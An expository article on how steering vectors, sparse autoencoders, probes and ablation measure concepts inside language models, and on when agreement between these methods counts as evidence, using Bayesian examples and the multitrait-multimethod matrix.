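# Testing interpretability methods against one another: agreement between steering, sparse autoencoders and causal ablation

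## What do steering, sparse autoencoders and ablation each measure?

A large language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a probability for each token that could come next. To do this, it computes many intermediate numbers, called activations. The model learned how to compute them during training, and nobody wrote down what they stand for. Interpretability is the field that tries to work this out. One of its long-standing questions is whether a model internally represents a given concept, such as the sentiment of a film review, and whether the model's output depends on that representation.

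Researchers commonly use three methods to study how a model represents or uses a concept. In steering, they add a vector to the activations while the model runs and see whether the output changes. They also train a separate network, called a sparse autoencoder (SAE), to break the activations into many parts, and then look for a part that matches the concept. In ablation, they remove something from the computation and see what stops working. Each method can mislead. A steering vector can change the output through a mechanism the model doesn't normally use, an SAE part can be poorly labelled, and an ablation can break a behaviour for reasons unrelated to the concept. Researchers therefore want to check the methods against one another, which only makes sense once it is clear what each one measures.

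The methods also have different starting points. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes reverse engineering, in which researchers take a network apart and then work out what the parts do, from concept-based interpretability, in which they start from a human concept and look for the part that matches it. SAEs are a form of reverse engineering, while the usual steering vector is concept-based, because someone has to pick the concept and collect examples of it. A match between an SAE feature and a steering vector is interesting because the SAE was trained without a list of concepts.

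### The residual stream and the idea of a direction

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer keeps one vector of numbers for each token position, and every layer adds its output to that vector. This running vector is the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the update at layer ℓ, leaving out a normalisation step, as

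h_ℓ = h_{ℓ−1} + Attn_ℓ(h_{ℓ−1}) + MLP_ℓ(h′_ℓ)

Here Attn is the attention module, which brings in information from other token positions; MLP (multi-layer perceptron) transforms each position separately; and h′ is the vector after the attention module has added its output. The stream at any layer is therefore the token's initial vector plus everything the layers have added so far. A vector that a researcher adds at layer 10 carries into later layers unless something cancels it. Removing a component only at layer 10 may have little effect, because later layers can add it back.

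Researchers usually look for concepts in directions, which are unit vectors that can point any way in the space of a layer's activations. Looking in single neurons, the individual coordinates of an activation vector, mostly fails because a neuron tends to respond to several unrelated things. In the residual stream, there is also no operation that makes one axis special. According to the linear representation hypothesis, a direction d can represent a concept, so that the projection h·d of an activation vector h measures how strongly the concept is present, and adding a multiple of d pushes the model's behaviour towards it. The strong version of the hypothesis covers all concepts, and the weak version only some. Barez and colleagues regard it as a useful approximation that holds in some settings, and they list counterexamples, including concepts that spread over several interacting subspaces.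 Most of the methods below assume some form of linearity.

A model probably represents many more concepts than its residual stream has dimensions. This is the superposition hypothesis, and it implies that the directions cannot all be at right angles. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, works out the cost in a toy model where each feature i has strength x_i and direction w_i. Projecting the activation onto w_i returns

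x_i + Σ_{j≠i} (w_i·w_j) x_j

The first term is the wanted value, and the sum is cross-talk from the other active features. The cross-talk stays small if few features are active at once, but it does not vanish. For the same reason, adding or removing one direction also slightly disturbs its neighbours.

### Mean differences and steering

Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, give a good example to follow through the methods. They generated short film reviews from a template with a slot for an adjective and a slot for a verb, both positive ("incredible", "enjoyed") or both negative ("horrible", "hated"). They ran these through small open models, recorded the residual stream at the adjective, and looked for a direction that separated the two groups. Their simplest recipe was the mean difference:

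v = mean(a | concept) − mean(a | no concept)

where a is the recorded activation at one layer. For sentiment, "no concept" means the negative reviews. Whatever the two groups share, such as the subject of films or the grammar of the template, cancels in the subtraction. Anything else that happens to differ between the groups stays in v along with the sentiment, which is why the choice of examples matters so much.

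To steer, one adds a multiple of v at a chosen layer while the model generates text:

h ← h + αv

The number α sets the steering strength, and a negative α steers in the opposite direction. Tigges and colleagues had the model continue a glowing opening about a film while they added increasingly negative multiples of the sentiment direction at the first layer. The continuations became steadily more negative and stayed more or less coherent. The researchers were wary of relying on this result alone because the added vector could push the activations off-distribution, meaning away from any values the model produces in normal use. They partly trusted it because the change was smooth and a gentler intervention, described below, supported the same conclusion.

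An average can also hide a lot of variation. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) measures how closely the activation differences of individual training pairs align with their mean. Steering works better on every measure of success in the study when they align well. If they point in different directions, their mean is a poor summary of whatever the model represents, and steering with it works poorly.

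The size of v is another problem, because a large enough vector in any direction might have an effect. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) used calibrated steering vectors that were much larger than the natural changes in the models' activations, so it compared each one with others of equal length. In a Llama model, the vector for the intended task had a normalised effect of 0.824, while four comparison directions scored between −0.316 and 0.085, so the effect looks selective. In a Qwen model, the intended vector scored 0.544, but three vectors built for comparison scored higher, between 0.612 and 0.665, and a random one scored 0.175. Testing only the intended vector in Qwen, or comparing it only with the random one, would have made the steering look successful.

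The same study changed which output labels stood for which answers while keeping the task fixed. The unedited models followed the new labels, but the steering vector's effect did not reverse with them. The vector may have pushed the model towards particular output words without changing how it handled the task, but the experiment does not establish what the large vector does.

### What a sparse autoencoder computes

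An SAE is a small network that takes in an activation vector and tries to reproduce it under a handicap. It has an encoder and a decoder:

f = σ(W_enc a + b_enc)

â = W_dec f + b_dec

The matrices W and offsets b come from training. The vector f is much longer than a, often by a factor of 4 to 16, and σ is a function that sets negative entries (in some variants, all entries below a threshold) to zero. The output â should be close to a. The handicap is sparsity: only a few entries of f may be non-zero for any one token. The standard training loss enforces this softly, by adding a penalty to the reconstruction error:

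‖a − â‖² + λ‖f‖₁

where ‖f‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries and λ sets how much sparsity counts. Top-k SAEs enforce it directly by keeping the k largest entries and zeroing the rest. The reason for wanting sparsity goes back to superposition. If any one activation really is a sum of a few directions out of a very large stock, a network that has to explain each activation with few directions has some chance of recovering that stock.

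Each entry of f, together with its weights, is an SAE feature. The encoder row determines when the feature is active, and the decoder column is the direction it then contributes to â. Training usually holds the decoder columns at length one, because otherwise the network could lower the penalty without changing â by making the entries of f tiny and the columns huge. Researchers who compare a steering vector with SAE features mostly use the decoder columns, since these are the vectors that the SAE adds up. The SAE never reproduces a exactly, and the part it misses is a problem when rebuilding a steering vector from its features.

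The features of a trained SAE have no labels. To label one, researchers run a large body of text through the model, collect the passages on which the feature is most active, and ask a person or another language model what these have in common. Tigges and colleagues used a similar method on their sentiment direction, which did not come from an SAE. They measured how far tokens of ordinary web text lay along the direction, divided the range into 20 equal bands, and had GPT-4 classify samples from each band as positive, neutral or negative. The two ends were clearly positive and negative, and the wide middle consisted of neutral words. Among the most extreme 0.1% of tokens at each end, GPT-4's classification matched the direction's for 78% to 89%, depending on how the team had computed the direction. A label based only on the top examples may be a poor guide to what moderate activity means.

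A mean difference for sentiment can have a positive and a negative end, but in the usual designs an SAE feature is either off or on to some positive degree. An SAE would therefore need at least two features for sentiment, one for each end. Tigges and colleagues found a direction x for emotionally charged words of either kind, and noted that if y is the sentiment direction, x + y stands for positive and x − y for negative. Suppose an SAE learned x + y and x − y as its two features, and x and y were perpendicular and equal in length. The mean difference would lie along y, and its cosine similarity with either feature (their dot product after scaling both to length one, so that 1 means the same direction) would be about 0.71 in absolute value. No single feature would match the steering vector, even though both methods were correct. Tigges and colleagues also suspected that their one direction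 would split into more specific kinds of sentiment.

### Probes

A probe is a simple classifier that predicts from an activation a whether the concept is present. It is usually a logistic regression, which learns a weight vector w and an offset b and outputs a probability that rises with w·a + b. A researcher can also use w as a steering direction, although a direction that separates examples well may not be the best one for changing behaviour.

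A probe with a flexible enough classifier can score well by fitting accidental regularities. Barez and colleagues recommend keeping probes simple and training a second one on randomly assigned labels. If this control probe does nearly as well, the first probe's score is weak evidence about the concept. Even a probe that passes this test may have found information left over from an earlier step that no later layer uses.

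### Kinds of ablation

Ablating a component of a network means replacing its output with something else, because the later layers still need some input from it. The choice of replacement matters more than one might think.

| Form | What takes the place of the original value | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | Zero is a neutral value here |
| Mean | The average over a reference set of texts | The average is neutral, and the reference set suits the task |
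| Resampled | The value from another input | The other input's content does not itself distort the result |
| Optimal | The constant that does least damage to the model's performance | The least harmful constant is the fairest stand-in for absence |
| Projecting out a direction | h − (h·d)d | The concept lies along d, and zero is neutral along d |

Zero ablation is the simplest kind of ablation and has the weakest justification. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that there is no reason to expect zero to be a component's resting state. If a component normally has a large constant output, setting it to zero removes that constant too, and later layers receive input unlike anything they had in training. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) found that more of the network had to be kept to preserve performance under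 zero ablation than under mean ablation, presumably because zeroing irrelevant components disrupted relevant ones.

How much the choice between zero and mean ablation matters depends on the model. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) ablated the 1% of units most involved in a grammatical task, replacing their activations once with zeros and once with their means, and compared the drops in accuracy. The two sets of results correlated at 0.988 or higher in five model families, but at 0.766 in Gemma and 0.541 in GPT-2. Average activations in the five families were very close to zero, so the two ablations were nearly the same operation, whereas GPT-2's averages were often well away from zero. Mean ablation of the selected units reduced performance by 7.88% on average, not much more than the 5.82% reduction from mean ablation of random units.

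Resampling avoids unnatural values by taking a real one from another run. In *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, Li and Janson (2024) use the term for drawing the other input independently at random, and call it "counterfactual ablation" when the other input is a matched partner; other authors call both resampling. Using a partner that differs only in the concept, such as the same review with the opposite adjective, comes close to changing only that concept, while a random input also brings in all of its other content. Li and Janson propose optimal ablation, which starts from the mean and then adjusts the replacement constants to minimize the model's loss.

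These forms replace a whole component. Projecting out a direction is finer, since it leaves everything at right angles to d untouched:

h ← h − (h·d)d

After this step h has no component along d. This is a zero ablation in one dimension, so the same doubt applies. If positive reviews have a component of 8 along d and negative ones 4, zero is not between them, and the operation makes every review look more negative than any real one. Setting the component to its average value μ, with h ← h − (h·d − μ)d, avoids this. The method also assumes that the concept lies only along d, but some of the concept may remain after the projection, and the projection may also remove some other concept.

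Tigges and colleagues used several of these on one task. They had Pythia-2.8b classify sentences from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a standard film-review dataset, and kept only sentences with a comma that the model got right, so accuracy started at 100%. Projecting out the sentiment direction at every token and layer reduced accuracy to 62% and cut the logit difference, the gap between the model's scores for the right and wrong answers, by 71%. Projecting out random directions changed either figure by less than 1%. For this experiment they used a direction optimised for its causal effect rather than the plain mean difference.

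They then restricted the ablation to commas, which have no sentiment of their own. Projecting out the direction there reduced accuracy by 18%, and replacing the entire comma vector with the average comma vector reduced it by 19%. The two ablations make different assumptions but gave nearly the same result, which suggests that nearly all of what the commas contributed to this task lies along that one direction.

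### Presence, sufficiency and necessity

The methods support three different claims, none of which implies the others. If a probe can detect positive sentiment in a layer's activations, or an SAE feature there is active whenever the text is positive, then information about sentiment is present at that layer. Steering tests whether adding the feature is sufficient to produce the behaviour, while ablation tests whether the feature is necessary, by removing it and checking whether the behaviour weakens.

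A steering failure is poor evidence that a concept is missing from a model. In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026), a nonlinear probe at layer 15 of Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, recovered all five families of factual concepts tested, with scores above 0.7, but steering with the mean difference at that layer had no effect. The paper's explanation is that a steering vector acts largely through the step that turns the final activation into scores for output words, and the vectors at this layer did not line up with anything in that step.

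If a behaviour survives ablation, the model may still have been using the feature, because a redundant copy or another pathway can fill in. If the behaviour weakens, the size of the measured loss depends on the baseline. Barez and colleagues define a necessity score as one minus the ratio of performance after ablation to performance before. On raw accuracy, the sentiment result gives 1 − 0.62, or 0.38. But guessing between two answers already gives 50% accuracy, so the ablation removed 38 of the 50 points above chance, which is the 76% that Tigges and colleagues report in their abstract.

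"Sufficiency" also has a stricter meaning than the one that steering tests. Barez and colleagues call a component sufficient if the behaviour occurs when only that component is active and neutral values replace everything else. Steering leaves the rest of the model active, and the added vector's effect may depend on much of it. Zhao accordingly says that steering suggests sufficiency in a context and that ablation suggests necessity on a particular distribution of inputs.

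A gentler test reassured Tigges and colleagues about steering, but its results depended heavily on the inputs. They took pairs of reviews with opposite sentiment and swapped only the component along the sentiment direction, which keeps that component at a value the model actually produces. With the mean-difference direction in Pythia-1.4b, the swap reversed the model's answer in 81.8% of the template reviews but only 17.4% of the Treebank sentences. Swapping along a random direction reversed it in 0.0% and 0.6%, respectively. The sentiment direction clearly affects the model's answer in both cases, but a claim of sufficiency based on the template reviews would be far too strong for ordinary sentences.

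Some studies now test the same direction by both adding and removing it. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) did so for an unusual type of response it calls a derail, in a model with 80 layers. Adding a direction from layer 40 produced the behaviour. The researchers then projected the same direction out at all 80 layers, since later layers could otherwise restore it. Derails fell from 21 of 50 responses to 9 in one half of the data, and from 23 to 5 in the other. Projecting out a random direction also disturbed the model, changing the wording of 42 and 44 of the 50 responses, but the derails persisted. The direction appears to account for most of the behaviour, and something else to account for the rest.

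SAE features can be tested in the same ways as any other direction, so researchers can compare the methods directly. Three comparisons recur in the literature. In the layer test, researchers check whether steering works best at the same layers where probes and SAE features pick up the concept most clearly and ablation does the most harm. In the reconstruction test, they rebuild a steering vector as a sum of SAE features and measure how much of the vector, and of its effect on behaviour, the sum preserves. In the third test, they ablate the aligned features, those whose decoder directions have high cosine similarity with the steering vector, and check whether the behaviour weakens.

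## When does agreement between methods count as evidence?

All three comparisons rely on the same argument. Steering, SAEs and ablation tend to produce different errors, so they are unlikely to all be wrong about a direction in the same way. If they agree, it is more likely that the direction represents the concept.

The argument fails if the methods share a mistake. In 2011, the OPERA experiment reported neutrinos travelling faster than light. Another experiment, ICARUS, checked the result with a different detector but the same neutrino beam from CERN. This check could reveal a fault in OPERA's detector, but a problem with the beam might have caused errors in both experiments.

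Philosophers of science describe this in terms of auxiliary assumptions, which are the things besides the hypothesis that must be true for a test to be evidence about it. According to *Robustness and the Event Horizon Telescope* (2024), a study of the first image of a black hole, agreement makes a result robust only to the extent that these assumptions vary between the tests. For example, a steering test assumes that the prompts isolate the concept, that the added vector is not too large, and that the output is scored correctly. An ablation test replaces the assumption about the vector's size with one about the neutral value it substitutes, but it often keeps the other two.

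### A worked example

Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 30% chance that some direction carries a concept. Each test passes with probability 0.8 if the direction does carry it and 0.3 if it does not. By Bayes' rule, one pass raises the probability to

(0.30 × 0.8) / (0.30 × 0.8 + 0.70 × 0.3) = 0.24 / 0.45 ≈ 0.53

If the tests' errors are unrelated, three passes give

(0.30 × 0.8³) / (0.30 × 0.8³ + 0.70 × 0.3³) = 0.1536 / 0.1725 ≈ 0.89

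Now suppose that, if the direction does not carry the concept, there is a 20% chance of an artefact that makes all three tests pass. Perhaps the positive prompts are longer than the negative ones, and the direction tracks length. Without the artefact, each test passes falsely with probability 0.125. The false-pass rate of any single test is still 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.125 = 0.3, exactly as before, so checking the tests one at a time would not reveal the problem. But the probability that all three pass falsely rises from 0.027 to

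0.2 + 0.8 × 0.125³ ≈ 0.202

and three passes now give

0.1536 / (0.1536 + 0.70 × 0.202) ≈ 0.52

| Tests passed, with no failures | Unrelated errors | Shared artefact |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 0.89 | 0.52 |

The third pass lowers the probability in the last column because a wrong direction that has passed two tests almost certainly did so through the artefact, which guarantees a third pass, while a correct direction passes only 80% of the time. This drop assumes that the artefact arises only for wrong directions. If it is equally likely for correct ones, and each test still passes them 80% of the time overall, three passes give 0.53. Either way, the second and third tests add almost nothing. Rarer artefacts also weaken the evidence. If the artefact rate is 5% instead of 20%, and each test's overall false-pass rate is still 0.3, three passes give 0.77.

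In this example, a bad test gives the same wrong answer every time, and philosophers have found that this affects the value of varied evidence. Hartmann and Bovens (2001), in *The Variety-of-Evidence Thesis and the Reliability of Instruments*, used Bayesian networks to criticise the idea that more varied evidence confirms a hypothesis more strongly. Claveau (2013), in *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, pointed out that unreliable instruments in their model answer at random. Consistent answers from one instrument therefore suggest that it is reliable, which can make up for the lack of variety. Claveau showed that variety regains its advantage if unreliable instruments are systematically biased instead, although this needs qualifying when independence is a matter of degree. A flawed set of prompts biases a test systematically, so the case for variety should be fairly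 strong in interpretability.

### The multitrait-multimethod matrix

Psychologists faced this problem in personality testing. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, argued that every test score mixes the trait the test is meant to measure with the effects of the method, such as a rater's tendency to judge a likeable person favourably on everything. Researchers cannot separate the trait from the method effects if they study one trait with two methods, or several traits with one method. Campbell and Fiske therefore proposed measuring several traits with several methods and examining all the correlations together.

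The same design works for concepts in a language model. Suppose researchers score 500 texts for sentiment and for formality, once by projecting the activations onto a mean difference and once by reading off the activity of an SAE feature. Each text then has four scores, and the matrix contains the correlation between every pair. The numbers here are made up:

| | Sentiment, mean difference | Formality, mean difference | Sentiment, SAE feature | Formality, SAE feature |
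|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, mean difference | (0.95) | | | |
| Formality, mean difference | 0.40 | (0.94) | | |
| Sentiment, SAE feature | 0.70 | 0.15 | (0.90) | |
| Formality, SAE feature | 0.20 | 0.65 | 0.35 | (0.88) |

The values in brackets are reliabilities, which measure how closely a method's results agree when researchers repeat it, for example with a fresh sample of training examples or another SAE. The correlations of 0.70 and 0.65 are between different methods applied to the same concept. For convergent validity, Campbell and Fiske required these correlations to be clearly above zero.

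Their other requirements concern discriminant validity. The 0.70 and 0.65 should be higher than the 0.15 and 0.20, where both the concept and the method differ, and ideally also higher than the 0.40 and 0.35, where the concepts differ but the method is the same. The concepts should also relate to one another in the same pattern whichever methods produce the scores. Checking this properly requires three or more concepts.

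Suppose the 0.15 and 0.20 were instead 0.68. The sentiment direction would then match the formality feature almost as well as it matches the sentiment feature, and the methods would probably be picking up something that both concepts share in these texts, such as length or topic. A paper that reported only the agreement about sentiment would still look convincing, because that figure would remain 0.70.

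Campbell and Fiske found this sort of failure throughout the published literature. In a 1934 study of schoolchildren, classmates' ratings of courtesy and honesty correlated at 0.74, but the courtesy ratings correlated at only 0.13 with a word-association test of courtesy. The ratings mostly reflected whom the children liked, or something similar. The word-association test also had a reliability of only 0.28, which limited its possible correlation with the ratings to about 0.48, still far above the 0.13 observed. If an SAE's features change from one training run to the next, that unreliability limits its agreement with other methods in the same way.

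The matrix is useful even if the methods are not fully independent. A shared method effect should raise all the correlations between two methods, including those for different concepts. If same-concept agreement is still clearly higher, the excess is evidence about the concept. Campbell and Fiske called this relative validity and thought it was probably the most anyone could hope for in practice. They also treated independence as a matter of degree. Two SAEs with different random seeds are very similar methods, so a match between them is mostly evidence of reliability. A match between an SAE feature and a mean difference from labelled examples is better evidence of validity because those methods have less in common.

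Researchers can only show that a measure differs from the alternatives they tried, so discriminant validity is never complete and the choice of alternatives matters a great deal. Campbell and Fiske's example was social poise, which is easy to tell apart from aesthetic interests but which researchers should also tell apart from leadership. Similarly, a sentiment direction would be easy to tell apart from a direction for programming languages, but much harder to tell apart from the direction for emotionally charged words that Tigges and colleagues found.

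### Where dependence comes from

The most common source of dependence between methods is probably the set of prompts. Any flaw in the prompts carries over into the mean difference, and researchers often use the same examples to pick SAE features and to measure the effect of ablation. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives a toy case in which all the doctors in a data set are male and all the men are doctors. A neuron that responds to doctors then looks the same as one that responds to men. Applying another method to the same data would not help, because nothing in the data separates the two explanations.

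Methods can also agree because they use the same activations. Mean differences, probes and SAEs may all start from the same vectors, recorded at the same layer. If a few coordinates of these vectors have very large values, they can dominate the mean difference, and the SAE has to reproduce them too, so the resulting directions may match because of the scale of those coordinates. Choosing the layer by steering and then applying the other methods only there also makes the comparison less independent, because it cannot show whether another method would have given better results at a different layer.

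The scoring can also create agreement. A language model often judges whether steering worked, and the same model may label the SAE features and score the ablation. If it mistakes enthusiasm for positive sentiment, it will do so in all three tests. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, found signs of a similar effect in AI benchmarks. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks. For the benchmarks of reasoning, comprehension and refusal, they used a regression to predict how similarly two benchmarks ranked the models, based on whether the two measured the same concept and whether they used the same answer format. The coefficient was 0.275 for format and 0.138 for concept. When they classified format only by whether a language model did the scoring, the format coefficient rose to 0.526 and the concept coefficient fell to −0.058.

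Not every concept appears in every format in these benchmarks, so the regression may not cleanly separate the effects of concept and format. But Desai and colleagues saw the same pattern in tests of social bias. Rankings for gender bias and racial bias within one benchmark were more alike than rankings for gender bias across different benchmarks. Someone who compared rankings only within one benchmark might conclude that the two biases are correlated.

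Agreement can also come from the way researchers select features. If they choose SAE features for their high cosine similarity to a steering vector, geometry nearly guarantees that steering with those features should have a similar effect to steering with the vector. Mechanistic Validity's *Philosophy of Science* calls agreement "pipeline convergence" when one method's output feeds into the other. Campbell and Fiske's data may include an early case. In an assessment of clinical psychologists, staff and teammates rated the same people, and the staff could see the teammates' ratings. Staff and teammate ratings of talkativeness correlated at 0.82, compared with 0.43 between teammate ratings and self-ratings. Other differences may also have contributed to the gap, since staff and teammates were both rating other people and both sets of ratings averaged three judges.

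Selection bias gets worse when researchers screen many features. Suppose they test 1,000 features that have no real effect, and each has a 5% chance of passing any one test. About 50 will pass the first test. If the second test uses the same prompts and the same judge, many of those 50 may pass again, because the accidents that helped them pass the first test will still be present. If it uses fresh prompts and its errors are unrelated to those of the first test, only about two or three will pass.

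### Design rules

These problems suggest using separate data for finding a direction and for testing it. One set of examples can be used to compute the mean difference, a second to choose the layer, steering strength and features, and a third only for the final test. The test data should differ in wording, length and topic, because random held-out examples from the same template contain the same flaws. For instance, the sentiment direction in Tigges and colleagues' study worked far less well on ordinary sentences than on template reviews. Ideally, the final test should also use a different judge or a score that needs no judge.

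Researchers should also decide what would count as failure before they run the test. Mechanistic Validity recommends specifying the metric, threshold and data set in advance, and warns against registering one metric and then reporting another that gives a better result. The choice of metric can make a large difference. In the sentiment study, the same ablation looked nearly twice as damaging when measured by logit difference as by raw accuracy.

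Thresholds matter in another way when two methods each return a list of features. A common measure of overlap is the Jaccard similarity, the number of features on both lists divided by the number on at least one:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Suppose the ten features most similar to a steering vector and the ten whose ablation does most harm have six in common. J is then 6/14, or 0.43. If the lists grow to 50 features and have 12 in common, J is 12/88, or 0.14. A researcher could call either result the main finding. Naming the main cut-off beforehand and reporting the others too removes the temptation to choose whichever cut-off gives the preferred result. Mechanistic Validity proposes that values above 0.6 between independent methods are strong evidence and that values below 0.3 are a warning. These thresholds are rules of thumb. The overlap expected by chance depends on the lengths of the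 lists and the number of candidates, just as chance agreement on layers depends on the number of layers and chance cosine similarity depends on the dimension of the activations.

The tests also need controls that could expose an artefact. A random direction of matching length is one, but the Qwen experiment in the previous section showed that it is fairly weak. Vectors and features for other concepts are better controls if they come from the same procedure, because they share the effects of the method. Mechanistic Validity's *Design Principles* adds an untrained model as a baseline and repetition across random seeds. An untrained model has learned no concepts, so a method that finds one there is reacting to something else.

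For ablation, a control on a second task also shows whether the damage is specific. Mechanistic Validity defines a selectivity ratio for circuits, the sets of components thought to carry out a task, and the same formula works for features:

S = (effect on the intended task − effect on the other task) / effect on the intended task

If removing a group of sentiment features lowers accuracy by 30 points on sentiment and 24 points on topic classification, S is 0.2. The features may be necessary for sentiment, but removing them harms topic classification almost as much.

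In the Bayesian example, suppose a control detects the shared artefact 90% of the time and never raises a false alarm. If the direction passes all three tests and the control finds no artefact, the probability that the direction carries the concept rises from 0.52 to 0.91. A fourth test with the same weakness would leave it at 0.52. The 0.91 is slightly higher than the probability after three passes from fully independent tests without a control.

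### What validation metrics leave untested

Even well-controlled agreement may leave some assumptions untested, and several papers from 2026 argue that interpretability researchers pay too little attention to this. Lin and Liu (2026), whose slogan is "Validation is not identification," distinguish in *Position* between a validation metric, such as the size of an ablation effect, and an identification assumption, a condition that must hold for a causal claim to follow from that metric.

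If steering with an SAE feature changes the model's output, that is evidence that the feature's direction matters causally. It does not test whether the SAE's dictionary matches the model's own features or whether the feature is indivisible. Lin and Liu cite experiments by Leask and colleagues (2025) that give reason to doubt both. About a third of the features in a larger SAE were missing from a smaller one trained on the same data, and features of the larger SAE could be broken down into combinations of features from the smaller one.

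Agreement between methods is evidence about only some of these assumptions. If a decoder direction matches a mean difference computed from separately labelled examples, the SAE probably did not learn that direction by accident. But the match is weak evidence about the rest of the dictionary, or about whether the concept is made of smaller parts. Another SAE might have divided the concept differently, and we could not discover this from three successful tests of one feature in the first SAE.

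Lin and Liu audited ten well-known interpretability papers, chosen to cover four types of method, to find out how often papers state their identification assumptions. One coder read each paper. None had a dedicated section on these assumptions, though six discussed them partially. None tested an assumption in a way that could have refuted it. Five treated a validation metric as causal support, and three did so in part. The other two distinguished the metric from causal support, and their main purpose was to criticise existing methods.

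Lin and Liu then had two coders examine 30 papers. Again, none had a dedicated section on assumptions, and between 19 and 26 used a validation metric in place of an assumption, depending on how strictly one resolved the coders' disagreements. All six SAE papers did so even on the strict count. This second audit is much weaker evidence than the first because the coders saw only titles, abstracts and basic details, and nobody would expect an abstract to contain a section on assumptions. The coders also agreed poorly about whether a paper disclosed its assumptions, with a Cohen's kappa (agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect) of 0.26. Lin and Liu acknowledge that the counts depend on the coding rules and that neither sample can show how common the problem is.

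Lin and Liu's proposal does not depend much on the counts. They want a paper that makes a causal claim to name its assumptions, test at least one or say what would count against it, and explain how the conclusion would change if the assumptions failed. They consider the objection that sections on assumptions might become boilerplate, and ask reviewers to distinguish serious tests from a checklist. When a paper compares methods, the most useful assumptions to name would be those that all the methods share, since agreement between the methods cannot test them.

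In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) argue that evidence that a component affects the output does not establish what role it plays. They draw on an example from neuroscience. Suddenly silencing one brain region in zebra finches disrupts their song at once, but birds with permanent damage to that region recover. The sudden silencing also disturbed regions downstream, so it exaggerated how much the song depended on the silenced region. In language models, ablation can instead understate how much the output depends on a component, because the model can compensate for the loss, to a degree that varies with the input.

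Steering and ablation may therefore agree that a direction matters without establishing its role. A direction that makes reviews more positive when added and less positive when removed could represent the reviewer's opinion or just promote cheerful words. Hu and colleagues recommend deriving different predictions from the rival accounts, including which later quantities should change and which should stay the same. Here, one could ask the model to report a positive opinion with a negative word. If the direction represents opinion, adding it should make that negative word more likely.

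Researchers may be comparing the wrong objects when they compare individual features. These can differ between separately trained SAEs even though the subspaces they span are reproducible. Two methods could then fail to agree on any single feature and still agree on the small group of features that carries the concept.

### Have researchers made these comparisons?

The *Case Study* in Mechanistic Validity, an online framework for judging claims about the internal mechanisms of neural networks, rates most SAE features as merely proposed and the best ones as close to "causally suggestive". It arranges the evidence in a multitrait-multimethod matrix with SAEs from two training runs, probes and analysis of the model's weights, but fills in only the comparison between the two SAEs. Their overlap is low to moderate for most features and higher for the strongest ones. About the rest of the matrix,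 it states that "No cross-method comparisons exist."

A feature's label comes from the texts that activate it most, so finding that it is active on texts matching the label is weak evidence for the label. Steering provides more independent evidence, but studies often steer at 5 to 10 times the feature's typical activity, where the effect may have little to do with the model's normal processing. Studies also rarely check whether a "deception" feature stays inactive on sarcasm or fiction, so there is little evidence of discriminant validity, meaning that the feature responds to deception and not to related concepts.

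At least two cross-method comparisons already existed when Mechanistic Validity last updated its taxonomy in May 2026, so the claim that there are none was too strong even then. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025) tested SAEs and linear probes on the same known concepts. It measured how well some feature tracked each concept, whether a concept was spread over several features, and whether a feature responded to only one concept (a question of discriminant validity). *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) compared how interpretable SAEs were with how well they steered, and found a weak positive rank correlation of about 0.30. Because it compared whole SAEs, it cannot show whether a particular feature and a particular steering vector represent the same thing.

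Researchers usually label a feature from the texts that activate it most, then confirm the label by steering with that feature alone. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) varies the steering strength and compares single features with groups of features and with random directions of matching geometry. In one test on Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, the rate of disclaimers in answers to questions about the model's identity rose and then fell as the steering coefficient increased. At +500, the model wrote in the voice of a contemplative philosopher instead. A single test at a well-chosen strength would have confirmed the label and missed this change. The study also found three features that could individually substitute for one another. Suppressing all three left recipes with intact grammar but placeholder words in place of content, whereas ablating them one at a time would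 have suggested that none was necessary.

*Steering LLMs?* (2026) argues that SAEs can outperform simple baselines at steering. This compares only performance, and two methods can perform equally well while working in different ways. *Disentangling Steering Vectors* (2026) comes closer to testing whether methods agree, as it uses SAEs to break mean-difference vectors into component directions that researchers can edit selectively. But the SAE receives the steering vector as input, so the pipeline itself produces part of the match. To count as convergence, the recovered features would also have to pass a test that wasn't used to select them, such as ablation on new prompts.

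The case study's narrower criticism is therefore stronger than its blanket one. Researchers do compare SAEs with other methods in these studies, but most of the comparisons measure performance or use one method's output as another's input. Filling in the matrix would require several closely related concepts, a direction for each concept from every method, and separate data for the final tests. Researchers would also need to report how much the methods agree when they are applied to different concepts, where agreement should be low.

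## Do the methods single out the same layer?

Singling out the same layer is the coarsest form of agreement between these methods. It is easy to test for, but it can also easily happen by chance.

### Running the test

In the sentiment example, the researcher fixes the texts and the token position, sets some texts aside for testing, and plots one curve across the layers for each method.

| Method | What to do at each layer | Value on the curve |
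|---|---|---|
| Steering | Compute the mean difference there and add it at that layer only | Change in how positive the output is |
| Probe | Train a classifier on the activations there | Accuracy on held-out texts |
| SAE feature | Pick the feature that best separates the training texts | Gap between its mean activity on positive and negative test texts, divided by its standard deviation |
| Ablation | Project the direction out at that layer only | Loss of performance on the task |

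Steering strength has to be comparable across layers. Activations usually get longer with depth, so a steering vector of fixed length is smaller relative to the activations in later layers. *From Stories to Features* (Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues, 2026) therefore scales each vector to the average activation length at its layer. At any layer, a strength of 0.5 adds a vector half as long as the average activation there.

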